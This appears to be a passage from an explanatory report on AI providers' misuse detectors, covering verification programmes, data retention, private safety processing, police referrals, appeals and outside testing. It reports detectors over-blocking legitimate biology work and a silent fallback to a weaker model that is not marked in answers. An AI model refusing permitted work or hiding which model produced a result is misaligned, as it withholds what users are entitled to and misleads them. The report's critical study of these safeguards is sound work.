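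Anthropic reported the 85% drop without giving the fallback rate before or after it, so the false positive rate is still unknown. The drop also doesn't show whether the new detector misses more misuse. Anthropic checked that it would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but published no catch rate. Some of the improvement must have been easy, because a detector that blocks nearly all of biology has many obvious mistakes to correct.

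Fable 5 still fell back to a weaker model for the harder cases of virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Such requests are dual-use, so a better detector wouldn't help much. Vaccine researchers, for example, may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

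Anthropic could make all these changes because the detectors were separate from the model. It changed the safeguard on frontier AI development two days after launch, replaced the cybersecurity detector within three weeks and the biology detector within two months, and announced no retraining of Fable 5 for any of them. It could also lift some limits and keep others. At launch, it planned a version for selected biologists that lifted the biology and chemistry limits but kept the cybersecurity ones. If refusal training had been the only safeguard, Anthropic would have had to train and test a separate model for each group of customers.

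### Looser limits for verified customers

Identity checks can settle some cases that the text leaves unclear. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

Verifying customers changes the probability in the cost rule, not the costs. Suppose one in 2,000 requests of a certain kind comes from an attacker and the threshold for flagging is 1 in 10,001. The provider should then flag every request of that kind. If verified security firms are 100 times less likely to be attackers, the probability for their requests falls to about one in 200,000, and the provider should allow identical requests from them. Anthropic now does something similar on a smaller scale for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, considering what it calls "account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards.

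The company has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Teams whose legitimate work is affected can apply to these programmes for adjusted safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes a later version of the model. The programmes suit organisations better than individuals, because a hobbyist who looks for bugs in free software, or a student without a laboratory, has less to show a reviewer.

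They also make a verified account more valuable to steal, because a thief gets the looser limits and the provider will be slower to suspect the thief's requests. The programme therefore has to protect the account as well as check its owner.

Unlike Anthropic, which had given everyone access and limited what they could ask, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to only a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request, and the Trump administration had approved the partners. OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks and said this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

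OpenAI now has a separate model for the riskiest security work. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026), the company trained it to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do if misused. TrustList's software directory listing, *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), states that customers need a place in OpenAI's highest cybersecurity access programme and then a further approval for this model. They must also use single sign-on and multi-factor login, which make an account harder to steal.

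A specialised model can be better at its job, and it can be trained to respect the limits of an authorised test, but it gives OpenAI another model to train, test and update. Mythos 5 took little extra work of that kind, because Anthropic was building the same model for Fable 5 anyway. Both companies still depend on checking customers properly, and neither has published how often a verified customer turns out to be an attacker.

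### When a release has to wait for the detector

In June, separate detectors let Anthropic sell a model that it considered too dangerous to sell without them. By November, it had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this voluntary step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed legislation to slow the development of the most capable models.

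The essay also announced a delay in training, which some news reports confused with the release pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the weights against theft and improve the model's alignment, and that it may extend the delay in January. The release pause depends on the detectors and has no set date.

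Anthropic had handled a similar problem in June by using a wide safety margin, and the passage doesn't explain why it didn't do so again. One possible reason is that a margin protects mainly against the detector's small errors and narrow jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak would allow more harm the more capable the model is, and a margin that blocks extra harmless requests doesn't prevent that. Another possible reason is that customers who already complain about false flags might not accept many more. A detector good enough for Fable 5 could therefore be inadequate for its successor, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

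A company with weaker finances or less cautious leaders might have released the models anyway. Each week of delay loses the company revenue, and its own employees decide whether the detectors are ready. Anthropic hasn't published the standard the detectors have to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell or whether a later decision to resume would be justified. Amodei's proposals include independent testing and evaluators with access like an employee's, which would give outsiders more of a say.

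The pause applies only to general release, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports. Anthropic could still offer a new model to a few verified organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. With so few customers, it can find out who they are and review much of what they do, so it relies far less on the detector.

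## Privacy, secrecy and the right to contest a flag

A provider has to keep a record of earlier conversations to find misuse spread over several of them. It also needs text for reviewers to read after a detector flags something, and confirmed cases for testing and retraining the detector. All of this means storing the words of customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

### What a provider has to keep

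For some detection, a provider only needs to store one number per customer, the probability that the customer is a plotter, and update it after every request. But if the provider keeps only that number, a reviewer has no requests to read, and the provider can't search old traffic when it learns of a new kind of attack. Some requests also look suspicious only when a detector compares them. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

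By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can include API requests, replies and detector outputs. Approved customers can instead have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI doesn't keep their text after processing it. Anthropic also had customers with zero retention, but from 9 June 2026 its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required every business using Claude Fable 5 to accept 30 days of storage, even if it had zero retention for every other Claude model.

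By default, no Anthropic staff can read this data. If an automated system flags an exchange, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Flagged exchanges can therefore accumulate, but if a plot moves slowly, the unflagged requests that would help a reviewer understand an old flag will have been deleted.

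Some customers couldn't accept even this. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the private questions. A model trained on those questions could score well without doing the reasoning, so the test is useful only while they stay private. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and Microsoft restricted its internal use of them.

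In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models. About two weeks later Anthropic announced a way for businesses to avoid having it hold their data.

### Keeping the text from the provider's staff

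The simplest way to reduce exposure is to redact names and other personal details before anyone reads a flagged exchange. Redwood Research suggests some redaction, but it can remove evidence. Anthropic investigated the chikungunya grant application partly because it named a military research institute, and a redacted copy might not have seemed worth investigating.

Reviewers could also use automated summaries, such as those in Claude's self-assessments, to dismiss some flags without opening the conversation. But a wrong summary could hide real misuse or make an innocent customer look guilty, and reviewers could only catch the error by reading the conversation itself.

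Both companies now offer a more thorough solution that leaves the text under the customer's control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related exchanges and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers. Its detectors check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen login details, and send flags directly to the customer.

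| Arrangement | Who controls the stored text | Who can review a flagged exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 30-day retention | The provider or its cloud partner | The provider's approved reviewers |
| Zero retention, with each exchange scored separately | Nobody at the provider keeps it | The customer, if it kept a copy |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, through its own storage or encryption keys | The customer, unless it shares the text |
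| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer |

Anthropic's system was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for Fable 5 and its successors, but eligible organisations can temporarily use these models with zero retention for their own internal applications. The detectors that score exchanges in real time still apply to this use.

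Customer-held logs work well when the customer is the victim of misuse, but badly when the customer is the suspect. If a thief uses a bank's API key, the bank's security team wants to know and can easily check whether the requests came from its own staff. But a company that secretly resells access would be reviewing the evidence against itself. Providers can reduce this risk by offering customer-held logs only to businesses they have approved, and Anthropic can withdraw its temporary zero-retention option in response to misuse.

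Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue to review flags. If misuse is rare, most of those flags will be false alarms. The provider doesn't learn which flags were correct unless customers tell it. Banks use that information as labels to retrain their fraud models.

Customers may also want proof that the provider can't read their text. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware that the machine's operator can't look into, and remote attestation, which lets a customer check what software is running there. Tetali argues that these give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are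 a particular problem for detectors, because the approach depends on changing them quickly and a customer would have to check each new version.

### Reporting customers to the police

A banned user can still carry out a plan, so Redwood Research would refer suspected bioterrorists to the FBI as well as banning them. The best-known dispute over such referrals concerns OpenAI's consumer product, ChatGPT, but referring an API user involves the same steps.

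In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI detected an account belonging to the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but the reviewers didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before contacting the police. The shooting took place on 10 February 2026. After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that they had used a second account.

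The detector therefore worked, but two later steps failed. The ban didn't keep the person out, even though OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return. The reviewers also had to judge from the text alone whether a worrying conversation was a plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria and would refer the same account today.

Survivors filed 30 lawsuits in September, after victims' families filed seven in April, arguing that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account (New York Times, 2026). The province has also sued, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

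The argument for reporting is strongest in a case like this one, where a reviewer has already judged the account bad enough to ban and lives may be at stake. A phone call takes the provider almost no effort, and the police can check things the provider can't, such as whether the person owns a gun. But one terrible case isn't enough to set the threshold, which also depends on how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. O'Leary's letter doesn't include that number.

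Wrongly referring a user to the police can do far more harm than wrongly refusing a request. When OpenAI first disclosed that it might report threats to the police, Al-Sibai described public anger at the scanning of private conversations. Storyboard18 reported critics' fears of "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. People with violent thoughts might also stop talking about them to a chatbot that could have pointed them towards help.

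OpenAI's current policy, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), adds stages of review to limit such mistakes. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context, a small number get a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It no longer requires the user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. This standard suits a threatened shooting better than a weapons project, which might pose a credible risk for months before the risk became imminent.

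In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the total without saying how many referrals led to arrests or charges. If one in ten concerned a real plot, the company reported about 20 people who were planning something and 180 who weren't in three months. Many people would accept that trade-off, but they would need the real figures to judge it.

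One referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer whom investigators accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the court's record of the conversations has a serious gap.

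The lawsuits could push providers to report more, because a company that faces 30 lawsuits over one missed referral and few over mistaken ones has a financial reason to refer any doubtful case. The police could then struggle with the volume of reports, as the American authorities did with banks' currency reports.

Governments also request stored conversations. OpenAI hands over user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many. Some customers want zero retention partly because a provider can't hand over text it never kept.

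### What customers should know about the rules

Secrecy makes a detector harder to evade, but customers can't follow a rule or contest a decision they don't know about. A provider can resolve much of this conflict by publishing its rules and telling customers when it has acted on a flag, while keeping its thresholds and training examples private. Similarly, a card company tells a customer that it has declined a payment but doesn't reveal the fraud score.

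Telling customers about a flag gives an attacker some information, so a provider might prefer to switch to a weaker model without telling them. This would be unfair to honest customers, who may blame the model or their own instructions for a poor answer. A researcher who didn't know about the switch could publish a false result about what a model can do.

Evaluators of Fable 5 had a mild version of this problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry but didn't mark it in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

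Customers who read only the launch post for Fable 5 also wouldn't have known about the limits on using it to develop frontier language models. Anthropic now tells customers that such requests, including those about designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, visibly fall back to Claude Opus 5. An academic who works on these subjects can at least choose another model in advance.

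Openness is harder when the provider is investigating a particular customer. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend zero retention for individual customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then to store and read exchanges that its detectors flag. It promises to notify those customers in writing beforehand. This notice protects innocent companies from secret surveillance, but it also warns any company misusing the API to stop before the monitoring begins.

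### Appeals and the cost of mistakes

Many of the errors affect researchers in flagged fields. Redwood Research also suggests charging perhaps five times the normal price for the separate biology service, partly to cover monitoring. A drug company could afford that more easily than a student. The plan also requires something like a passport, so it would exclude people who don't have an accepted document or can't safely give one to a foreign company. An identity check can't distinguish these people from someone who is deliberately hiding their identity.

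Enforcement can penalize people for what others did. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, so a small developer may need its own monitoring system to avoid losing access. Redwood Research would consider banning a banned user's close associates, at least temporarily. This would make it harder for the banned user to continue through a friend, but it would also punish colleagues who knew nothing about the misuse.

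Remedies differ by company and by penalty. OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions, but its policy doesn't say how long a review takes or how often appeals succeed. For blocked requests to Fable, Anthropic offers a feedback button and says that reports of mistakes help it narrow the safeguards. This may help future customers, but it doesn't give the customer who was blocked a decision on their case, as an appeal would.

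Privacy makes appeals harder. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can penalise a customer based on a signal without anyone at the company reading the exchange. A customer who wants a person at OpenAI to reconsider may have to share the confidential text that the system was supposed to protect. A law firm might need its client's permission to do that.

Even if providers published their reversal rates, the figures would be easy to misread. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them by mistake. Fifty of the wrongly banned customers appeal, along with 100 of the others, and the provider reinstates 40 accounts, all wrongly banned. The provider has granted 27% of appeals and reversed 4% of its bans, but 10% of the bans were wrong. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody contested.

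### Whether outsiders can test a detector

Outsiders can measure some false positives by sending harmless requests. Vals AI, a company that tests models, did this in effect when it gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the model scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals counted them as failures, so the detectors must have blocked more than a third of the questions. The result is out of date because Anthropic refined the biology detector in August, and a provider can change its detectors again at any time.

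A catch rate is much harder for outsiders to measure, because they would have to send harmful requests. Under Redwood Research's plan, the provider would permanently ban anyone it caught trying to jailbreak the model and would consider suing them for breach of contract. These penalties deter attackers from practising, but they would also deter independent researchers from checking the provider's claims. The plan does allow approved red teams, which should tell the provider about any jailbreak before publishing it. But the provider would be choosing its own examiners unless a government body such as AISI also had a right to test the detectors.

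For now, the public depends mainly on what providers choose to report. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, that will cover how well its safeguards against violence work. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to reporting particular figures, such as the number of bans or of referrals by country. The most useful figures would be how many flags reviewers confirmed, how many bans a second review found to be wrong, and how many secret test attacks the detectors missed. OpenAI could publish these as totals without telling attackers anything about how to word a request.
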